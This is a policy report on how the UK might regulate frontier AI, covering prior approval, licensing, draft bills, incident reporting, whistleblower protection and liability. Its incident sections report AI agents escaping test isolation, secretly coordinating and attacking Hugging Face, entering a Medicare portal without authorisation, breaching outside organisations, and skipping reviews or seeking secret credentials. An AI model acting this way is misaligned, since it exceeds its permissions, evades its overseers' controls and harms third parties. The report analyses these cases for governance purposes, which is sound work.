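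To illustrate the premise about costs with invented numbers, suppose that launching six weeks early would earn a developer £200 million but carry a 1% chance of causing £50 billion of damage. The expected damage is £500 million, so the early launch would be a net loss for society. But if the developer could pay only £5 billion in claims, its own expected cost would be £50 million, and the launch would look profitable.

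Many economists would rather make the company pay for the damage, or insure against it, than make it get permission before a release. This could work well if an AI agent wiped a shop's customer database, but it works badly if victims can't prove which model an attacker used, if the loss is larger than any insurer could cover, or if people die, because compensation comes too late for them.

The premise about testing is the weakest, because a model may recognise a test or gain abilities after release. But a dangerous result is more informative than a reassuring one. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network left no reasonable doubt that the model was good at hacking. Testing is therefore a much better basis for a power to refuse models that fail than for a certificate for models that pass.

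Regulators can also misjudge test results, because the public blames them for disasters they allowed but rarely notices benefits they delayed. The US tightened its rules for approving drugs in 1962, and in the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many new drugs had reached patients in Britain before patients in the US, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". Deadlines, published reasons and appeals can reduce this bias towards caution. Leaving the decision to developers creates a bias towards release, since they earn money from launching. AISI has already found dangerous behaviour that did not show up in a developer's own figures.

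These arguments justify prior approval for a small group of releases. For other frontier models, a standstill with a power to impose a hold would deal with most of the same dangers with less burden.

### What medicines approval can and cannot teach

Britain had a voluntary scheme for vetting new medicines before the law required them to be licensed. Thalidomide, which doctors prescribed from 1958 until its withdrawal in 1961, caused severe birth defects. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs. It had no legal powers, but drug companies agreed not to market new medicines without its approval. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and compulsory licensing began in 1971. Like AISI, the committee relied on cooperation, but drug companies had promised to accept its decisions, and AI developers have made no such promise to AISI.

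A drug company usually tests a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then often thousands, and compares patients who take it with patients who don't. The burden is on the company to convince the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency that the drug works, that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that it can make every batch to the same standard. The agency's standard limit for a decision is 210 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

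Drug approval works because a medicine has a defined use. The agency approves a drug for a particular condition and dose, so a trial can measure whether it works, for example by counting how many patients had another heart attack within a year. A frontier model has no single use, so no trial could measure whether it works for everyone. A developer may also update a model twice within a month, whereas a tablet's ingredients stay the same.

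A medicine mostly endangers the patients who take it, but a model can endanger people who never use it, because criminals look for ways round its safeguards. If someone publishes a phrase in July that defeats a filter, the risk testers measured in June is out of date, even though the model hasn't changed.

Drug approval also sometimes misses serious risks. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after US regulators approved it, when a longer trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. AI testers have the advantage of speed, since they can run the same hacking test 300 times in a week, while a drug trial may follow 300 patients for years.

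The UK could follow medicines law and approve a model for a particular use. A regulator can't honestly certify that a frontier model is safe for everything, but it could approve the model for sale through the developer's own servers, with a named filter switched on, to customers whose identity the developer has checked. The developer would have to apply again to sell it without the filter. Medicines law also allows conditional approval, which lets a company supply a drug for an urgent need while it collects more evidence.

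### Licences for developers, data centres and applications

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes licences that would apply long before release. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and would have to show how it would shut down a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Cloud companies and data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third licence, which would be approved automatically if they did not significantly increase the model's capabilities. A new AI Security Board could order the shutdown of any model or application.

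The compute threshold is very low. A data centre at the threshold of 10¹⁷ operations a second would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips can reach that speed, so the licence could cover universities and ordinary companies with no prospect of training a frontier model. A low threshold does make it harder to split a training run between several small data centres, but a duty to report large customers would achieve much of this without a licence.

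The regulator would also enforce bans on certain capabilities, even in models below the compute threshold. One example is a ban on AI systems improving or developing other AI systems. Developers already use AI every day to build their next models, and the ban would stop this. It might be justified, but Parliament would have to decide how much help from AI a human programmer could accept.

### American approval bills

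The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy an advanced model unless they took part, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. This is weaker than prior approval, because a developer could comply by handing over what the department asked for, whatever the tests found. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

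A newer bill, proposed in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would first pause the development of models above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and made its rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). It would also permanently ban superintelligence.

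The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is not yet clear what form their work on AI will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump, whose June order ruled out compulsory licensing, could veto a bill.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill in the Commons for his own ban, arguing that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). ControlAI drafted the bill. The version it published, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* (ControlAI), defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise, circumvent or displace the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

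Testers would struggle to apply this definition because they can't test a model against the British state. The draft therefore also bans steps towards such a system. Ministers would have to list "precursor skills", including the ability to break into computer networks without meaningful human direction. Deliberately making a material improvement in one of these skills would be an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

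A developer's good intentions would not be a defence, so a British security company that trained an AI agent to find weaknesses in its clients' networks could commit the offence. Because the bill would apply only to activities carried out in the UK, it would affect Google DeepMind most.

The draft contains two powers to stop work, which could be useful in a less drastic law. Ministers could issue an emergency direction if they reasonably believed that a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. They would have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough. The direction could last six months, and they would have to give Parliament their reasons for renewing it. Ministers could also issue a suspension notice over an actual or likely breach that risked contributing to superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension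 notice and provides no appeal against either measure. A UK law should include a time limit and an appeal for both.

The government will not support the bill but is exploring narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Private members' bills rarely become law without government support. Mondaq gave the date of the bill's second reading, its first main debate, as 13 November and expected the bill to make little further progress. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day.

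### Anthropic's test of imminent catastrophe

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power to US lawmakers. Its draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

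Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development or use. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72 hours would not start when the evaluator first noticed the danger. If the evaluator noticed it on the second day of a month-long assessment, the department might not hear about it for weeks.

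A judge would protect developers from a minister who disliked them, and Anthropic has reason to want that protection after its disputes with the Trump administration. But the word "imminent" could prevent the government from acting against some of the worst risks. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model would help a novice make a pathogen, but the work would take a year and hardly anyone would attempt it. A judge could accept that thousands of people might eventually die and still find that the danger was not imminent. If the developer had published the weights, they would have been available for months by the time someone was close to succeeding.

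California's SB 53 uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess, but requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". That wording would suit a refusal better than "imminent", which is more appropriate for an emergency suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

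### A model that anyone can download

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on 1 June. In May, AISI tests a version without safeguards and finds that it gives people with no scientific training serious help with a biological weapon. The developer replies that the public version refuses such requests. Those refusals would be relevant if the developer kept the model on its own servers, but people who download the weights can remove them. The regulator should therefore base its decision on what the model can do without safeguards.

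The regulator has to act before the developer uploads an open-weight model. It could allow the developer to sell access through its own servers for six months while outside researchers look for problems, or to publish a smaller model that lacks the dangerous ability. If neither option reduced the risk enough, the regulator could refuse the release. The developer should bear the burden of proof, but only for the dangers that ministers have listed, because nobody could prove that an open-weight model would never cause harm of any kind.

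The regulator should also ask how much the release would add to the existing danger. If people can already download an equally capable model, a refusal would deprive researchers of a useful tool and protect almost nobody. If the best open models are about six months behind the leading ones, a refusal may only delay the danger until another developer publishes something similar. That delay could still help if laboratories that make DNA to order used the time to improve their checks on customers.

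A foreign developer with no business in the UK could ignore a refusal, and duties on UK hosts would not stop a determined criminal from getting a copy of the model. Prior approval would therefore be much more effective against open releases by developers with business in the UK than against open releases in general.

### A dangerous model that defenders need

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Computer Weekly reported that the model was said to have found thousands of vulnerabilities, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. This ability could help software companies repair their products or help criminals break into them.

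A regulator that could only approve or refuse the model would have had two bad choices. Approving it for everyone could have given criminals the model before software companies had fixed the flaws it found, while refusing it would have left those flaws for another developer's model to find. Anthropic's restricted release was probably better than either, but the decision was Anthropic's own, and nothing in UK law would have stopped another developer from selling a similar model to the public.

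With a power to impose conditions, the regulator could make such a restriction binding. For example, it could require the developer to check each customer's identity, keep records of how they used the model, and cut off anyone who attacked a system without permission. Customers would have to report the flaws they found to whoever maintained the software. The conditions could expire after six months unless the regulator showed they were still necessary, because a restriction has little value once similar models are on general sale.

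Someone would also have to choose the first customers for a restricted release. A developer may favour large companies that could become valuable clients over volunteers who maintain free software that a hospital may depend on. The regulator could allow a restricted British release only if the developer offered access to the National Cyber Security Centre and some of these volunteers. But it could not force an American company to launch in Britain, and demanding conditions might lead the company to offer the model only at home, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

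Anthropic's proposed test might not have allowed the government to restrict Mythos Preview at all, because officials would have had to show that a billion-dollar attack was imminent. Sobel's bill could have made it a crime to develop the model's hacking ability in Britain, even for defence. Conditions on release would fit this case better than either proposal.

### Who should set acceptable risk?

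The Commons committee wanted ministers to decide which risks are unacceptable. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept for better medicines or cheaper software. Developers have even less, because they receive much of the benefit while other people bear much of the risk.

In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested such a limit for major industrial sites. Under it, the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people would be intolerable if its estimated frequency was more than once in 5,000 years. Anthropic's draft threshold uses a similar number of victims but, as reported, gives no figure for the probability, so it is less precise than it looks.

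A limit of one catastrophe in 5,000 years would encourage developers to produce impressive calculations based on guesses, because nobody has records for frontier models like the decades of records engineers use to estimate how often a valve fails. Ministers could instead set limits that testers can check. For example, they could forbid a general release if volunteers using the model did substantially better than volunteers using only the internet on a harmless laboratory task similar to one step in making a pathogen. Ministers would still have to decide how large a difference to allow, but their choice would be visible to everyone.

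Ministers should not decide individual cases, though. If they had that power, the US government might press them about a particular model during trade talks. A better arrangement would follow monetary policy, where the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it. Ministers could propose the limits on AI risk, with published advice from AISI, and Parliament could vote on them. The regulator would then apply the limits to each model. If ministers wanted to relax a limit because a popular model had exceeded it, they would have to ask Parliament openly, and the new limit would apply to every developer.

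## Reporting after release: incidents and published safety information

A regulator can suspend a dangerous service only if it finds out that something has gone wrong. Tests and audits will miss some problems, and the developer or its customers will usually notice them before officials do. A law can require companies to report incidents to an authority and to publish safety information.

### Reports for officials and information for the public

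Suppose an AI agent wipes a pharmacy chain's prescription records. If the developer reports this the next day, officials can warn other pharmacies that use the same agent. The report can include the exact instruction that caused the failure, because it stays confidential. A published safety framework would be little help in responding to the failure, but the chain could have read it before buying the agent and noticed that the developer had never tested the agent on medical records.

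Most publication duties apply at or before release. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* lists risk thresholds, governance and the security of model weights among the framework's contents. The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. According to CalMatters (2025), the report covers the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use, how the company deals with catastrophic risk, and whether an independent third party reviewed that work.

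These documents can still be weak. According to the California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for them and asks developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer can face a penalty if it breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The possible penalty gives the framework some force, but it is also a reason for the company's lawyers to keep the promises vague.

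The EU relies more on confidential documents. Developers that sign its Code of Practice publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where the public needs them to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The UK does not require developers to publish safety information about frontier models, and has only the promises that companies made at the Seoul summit.

Duties to report incidents can begin long before release. A model may deceive its developer during internal use or attack an outside company during a test. California's reporting duty covers unreleased models. Large developers there must send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

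### How the incident rules compare

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Injury or death from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Largely the same events as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious cybersecurity breaches | Incidents that harm, or could harm, the systems behind essential and digital services |
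| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of models with systemic risk | Operators of those services, including data centres and IT providers |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The sector's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full report |
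| What becomes public | An annual anonymised summary | An annual report by the state | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically, but some providers must tell affected customers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

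California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as one, even though it could never get the copy back. An incident generally has to cause harm to count. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

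The EU Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A UK law should copy the update requirement, because a company that discovered a break-in a day ago can rarely say how it happened.

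California's 24-hour rule differs from the British one in that developers send the urgent warning to whichever authority can act on it, such as the police. Their 15-day reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. The $1 million fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue, because only companies with revenue above $500 million can face it. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report.

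Illinois based its SB 315 on the Californian framework and added annual audits. A developer with a reporting system that meets California's requirements could probably adapt it for Illinois, and for a UK law that required similar information.

### What SB 53 has shown so far

Before SB 53 took effect, companies had a poor record of reporting incidents voluntarily. According to CalMatters, a Stanford University group that tracks transparency found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly produced incident reports. The companies' average transparency score had also fallen over the year.

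Nobody outside the state government yet knows how many incidents developers have reported under the law, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. Anonymity in the summary may not conceal a developer's identity, because only a few companies train frontier models and most readers could work out which one had lost control of several hundred agents in July.

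The published frameworks have at least given outsiders something to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI disagreed and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 makes this dispute a legal question for the state's Attorney General, whereas previously it would only have been an argument about a broken promise.

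In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies. They conclude that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about incidents, and that officials need a way to identify urgent reports. Several of the most serious events of summer 2026 probably fell outside the legal definition, which supports this conclusion.

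### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's main proposal on incident reporting is a cybersecurity law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Operators of essential services, such as energy companies and hospitals, already have to report incidents that significantly disrupt their services. The bill would also require reports from medium and large data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical.

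The Bill would also widen what providers must report. The current rules cover only incidents that actually have an adverse effect, whereas the Bill also covers those "capable of having" one, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament*. Providers would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, both to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, as Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) explains. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in September that the government had broadened the test again by expanding the data that providers must consider.

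The Bill is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Ministers at first refused to mention AI in the reporting rules. In February an MP proposed an amendment with criteria for incidents involving AI. The minister replied that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would put "undue priority" on one source of risk (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). The MP withdrew the amendment.

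By the autumn the government's position had changed. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions", and promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents of this kind (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported that, in his speech the same day, he said changes to the Bill would include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses.

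The amendment that followed a week later is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, Telecompaper reported. The Bill sets a firm 24-hour reporting duty for cyber incidents in general, but its rules for AI are much less certain because ministers have left most of the detail to secondary legislation.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to a bigger problem. She said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the duty to report AI incidents "might only apply to the 'victims'", meaning the operators of essential services and not the AI companies. This is a fair description of the 24-hour duty. If an AI agent disrupted a water company's computers, the water company would have to report it. The model's developer would not, unless a regulator had designated the developer as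 a critical supplier or the developer was one of the other regulated businesses.

An authority still needs reports from victims as well as developers. The water company knows which pumps stopped and for how long, which the developer may never find out. But the company may not know that the attacker was an AI agent, which model the agent used, or whether the same model attacked anyone else.

The Bill also leaves out large parts of the economy and most of government. The government's *Summary of the Bill* notes that the existing rules do not cover the whole economy. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes Lord Birt's proposal for a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend adding sectors as threats emerged. The government has so far rejected a single regulator.

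Another gap is that nothing in the Bill as introduced would send information about incidents to AISI, as PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns to pause frontier AI development, pointed out in evidence to MPs. Suppose an AI system that schedules maintenance at a power station fails in an unexpected way. The regulator would record how many customers lost power, but might not recognise a fault in the model that could also affect hospitals. PauseAI UK proposed that the National Cyber Security Centre, which receives the reports, should send AISI the technical details of incidents involving AI within 72 hours. This would cost very little, and supporting it does not require accepting the group's wider views.

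### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent entered the portal.

California's definition would probably not cover the event. Unless the agent's intrusion led to an injury or catastrophic harm, it would count only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The EU Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches is a better fit, though lawyers could argue about whether the breach was serious and whether EU rules apply to an Australian victim.

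If the event did qualify, California's 15 days would start when OpenAI discovered it. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 1 August, the report was due on 16 August and was 25 days late. If it discovered the intrusion on or after 26 August, the report was on time. Under New York's 72-hour deadline or the EU's five-day deadline, the report would have been late for any discovery date in August.

However, more than half of the delay came before August, and none of these deadlines would have shortened that part. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will have an impact only if companies also monitor what their agents do. His company may benefit from that advice, but the Medicare case supports it. A reporting duty that starts on discovery can give developers a reason not to look for incidents.

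A UK law could require developers to keep records of what their agents do on the internet and to check those records within, say, seven days. The deadline for reporting an incident would run from when the developer had reasonable grounds to suspect one, or would have had them if it had made the required checks. If an automatic monitor raised an alert on 19 June and nobody read it until August, the developer could not claim to have discovered the problem in August.

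The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not have helped much if the portal had been British. An NHS hospital trust would have to report an intrusion, but only after noticing it. A benefits website run by a government department would probably fall outside the rules. In either case, officials would have had to wait for OpenAI to tell them voluntarily.

If the law had required developers to report incidents abroad, a British authority would have heard about the portal soon after OpenAI did and could have searched government websites for similar activity. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. A regulator with the full list of those organisations would know whether any were in Britain.

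Britain should share information with other countries too. Telecompaper reported that the government plans to limit sharing information internationally under the Bill to countries in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Australia belongs to the alliance, so Britain could warn it about a similar intrusion. It is less clear how Britain would warn Japan or India.

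### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, according to Mondaq.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Under the British 24-hour rule, Hugging Face would have reported first, if the rules covered it. The National Cyber Security Centre would have learned in mid-July that someone had broken into an important AI company, but not that another AI company's test had gone wrong.

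Counting from 20 July, New York's law, which does not take effect until January 2027, would have required a report by 23 July, the EU Code by 25 July and California's law by 4 August. OpenAI made its role public before the end of July, so it acted within California's deadline.

It is harder to say whether California law required a report. Nobody has reported an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. But the agents got round the isolation OpenAI had set up, which brings the case close to the rule on deception. OpenAI could argue that this happened during an evaluation designed to make the models hack. The state could answer that the evaluation was designed to make them hack a practice target, not to secretly cooperate and attack a real company. The state has the better argument, but the duty to report an incident on this scale should not depend on the meaning of one clause.

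A compulsory report would also have given officials more information than the first public announcement did. OpenAI later found that the models had used publicly exposed credentials on other services, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Under the EU Code, a developer would have to send findings like these to the authorities in updates every four weeks while the investigation continued.

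### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The cause was more ordinary than in the Hugging Face case. According to Mondaq, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner meant that models could reach the internet when they should have been in a closed test environment. Anthropic did not think the models had deliberately tried to escape.

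This makes it even less likely that California's definition applied. Without deception or injury, there may have been nothing to report, although three organisations had suffered intrusions. A better definition for the UK would cover any case where a frontier model gains access to an outside computer system without permission, whatever the model appeared to be trying to do. All three 2026 cases would meet it. The law could require that the system belong to someone who had not agreed to take part, which would exclude trivial cases such as an agent opening a colleague's shared folder by mistake.

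The reporting deadline in this case would have started to run only because Anthropic chose to look through its old tests. Some of the breaches dated back to April, and the victims could have gone without an explanation for months longer. When one developer reports a new kind of failure, the regulator should be able to require the others to check for it and reply by a fixed date. If the regulator had had this power in July, officials would not have had to rely on Anthropic's initiative, and they would also have heard from developers that found nothing.

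Outside testers also complicate the reporting duty. TechRadar reports that the Israeli company Irregular was evaluating the agents in several of the 2026 incidents. Testers may see the warning signs first, but their contracts may stop them from telling anyone except the developer. The law should let them report directly to the regulator, and require them to if the developer doesn't. The same rule should apply to AISI, whose own testing has led a model to take unsanctioned actions.

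### Near misses and the lesson from aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance and the approach chart. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

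The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a system for reporting such events, but pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Britain also has a confidential system, and the law requires pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report certain dangerous events within 72 hours.

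AI agents already produce near misses. Miller, whose company HelmGuard sells AI security, says its own agents skipped required reviews and installed unapproved software. One tried to obtain secret credentials from HelmGuard's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. He writes that under the Bill, a company would report such a near miss voluntarily, if at all.

The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot who reports a near miss loses little and may help to save other pilots, but an AI developer that reports one tells the authorities about a weakness in its product, possibly weeks before a launch. The regulator could also receive far too many reports. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and its safeguards blocked one action in every thousand tasks, the regulator would receive 1,000 reports a day and would soon stop reading them.

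PauseAI UK suggested a useful way to reduce the number of reports. A failure would count as significant if it involved a kind of AI behaviour new to the sector, even if someone prevented the harm. A hospital could not easily know what other hospitals had seen, so the group expected regulators to keep a shared list of known failures. Developers could then report new or severe near misses individually and send a monthly count of the familiar ones. A sudden rise in the count would still be a warning. But the counts would need careful interpretation, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than one that does little monitoring.

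The regulator should not be able to fine a developer for a near miss that the developer reported promptly and did not cause deliberately, but concealing a near miss should be an offence. Otherwise, a developer would be safer not reporting one.

The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may be because organisations are getting better at recognising these attacks, and regular reporting rules would make it easier to tell how much.

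### Employees who report what their company has not

All these duties depend on a company admitting that something happened. Its employees may be the only other people who know. Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the authorities that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also set up a channel for them to report anonymously within the company, and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. An engineer on another team who came across logs of the Medicare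 intrusion would have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

The UK's general law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, is broader in one way, because it covers workers in every kind of job. It protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to health or safety. A contract cannot take this protection away. However, a worker may struggle to show that an AI incident fits one of these categories. If an agent broke into a company's network and no human intended it to, it is not obvious that anyone committed a crime. A legal duty to report incidents would help, because hiding one would then breach a legal obligation.

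Workers also need an official body to which they can report concerns. The 1998 Act makes it easier to go to a body on a government list than to a journalist, and any new frontier AI regulator should be on that list from its first day. The regulator would need staff who can judge a technical complaint. An employee may have misread a test result or have a grudge against a manager, so the regulator should treat a complaint as a reason to demand records, not as proof.

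British employment law mainly protects people who work in Britain, but most of the engineers who build frontier models work in California. A UK regulator could accept reports from these engineers and keep their names secret, but it could not stop a company in San Francisco from firing them.

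## How duties before and after release would work together

A UK law would probably need both testing before release and incident reporting afterwards, though it could rely mainly on one of them. Tests can't anticipate everything customers will do with a model, and incident reports come too late to protect the first victim. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1980s, between safety rules, which apply before anyone suffers harm, and liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay afterwards.

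### When to set rules and when to rely on consequences

The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that favour one method or the other:

- who knows more about the risk, the people creating it or the authorities
- whether those people could pay for all the harm they might cause
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- how much each method costs to run.

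The paper's framework, published in a law journal in 1984, suits simple accidents well. If a man cuts down a tree and it lands on his neighbour's garage, liability works because he knew the tree better than any official could, he can probably pay for the damage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Governments regulate nuclear power in advance because an accident could cost more than the operator owns, and someone who develops cancer years later may be unable to prove the cause.

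Developers know more about some frontier AI risks, and the government knows more about others. A developer knows how it trained its model and how its customers use it. AISI has tested rival models and can compare them, and the intelligence agencies know more about who might attack a water company.

Developers may escape lawsuits over harm their models cause, which is an argument for rules. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank login a criminal steals may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people often do not know that an organisation has used AI to make a decision about them. Incident reporting could reduce this problem if the regulator told victims which model had harmed them.

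Liability costs less to enforce than a duty to notify before release. If developers release 100 models in a year and one causes serious harm, a court has to examine one model, while a regulator has to read 100 notices. Shavell (2012) developed this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Duties to report incidents have the same advantage, since officials only have to act after an incident.

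### What a developer could afford to pay

In the earlier example, a launch had a 1% chance of causing £50 billion of harm, so society's expected loss was £500 million. The developer's expected loss was only £50 million, because it could not pay more than the £5 billion it was worth.

Suppose an extra safety measure costs £100 million and would halve the risk. It would save society £250 million on average, so it is worth buying. But it would save the developer only £25 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

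The chance of escaping a lawsuit widens the gap:

| Developer's worth | Chance that it has to pay | Developer's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 billion | 100% | £50 million | £500 million |
| £5 billion | 50% | £25 million | £500 million |
| £500 billion | 100% | £500 million | £500 million |
| £500 billion | 50% | £250 million | £500 million |

The largest developers are closer to the bottom half of this table. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay for the harm they cause. It gave more weight to other problems, such as competition that rewards speed and managers who expect to have left before a rare disaster happens.

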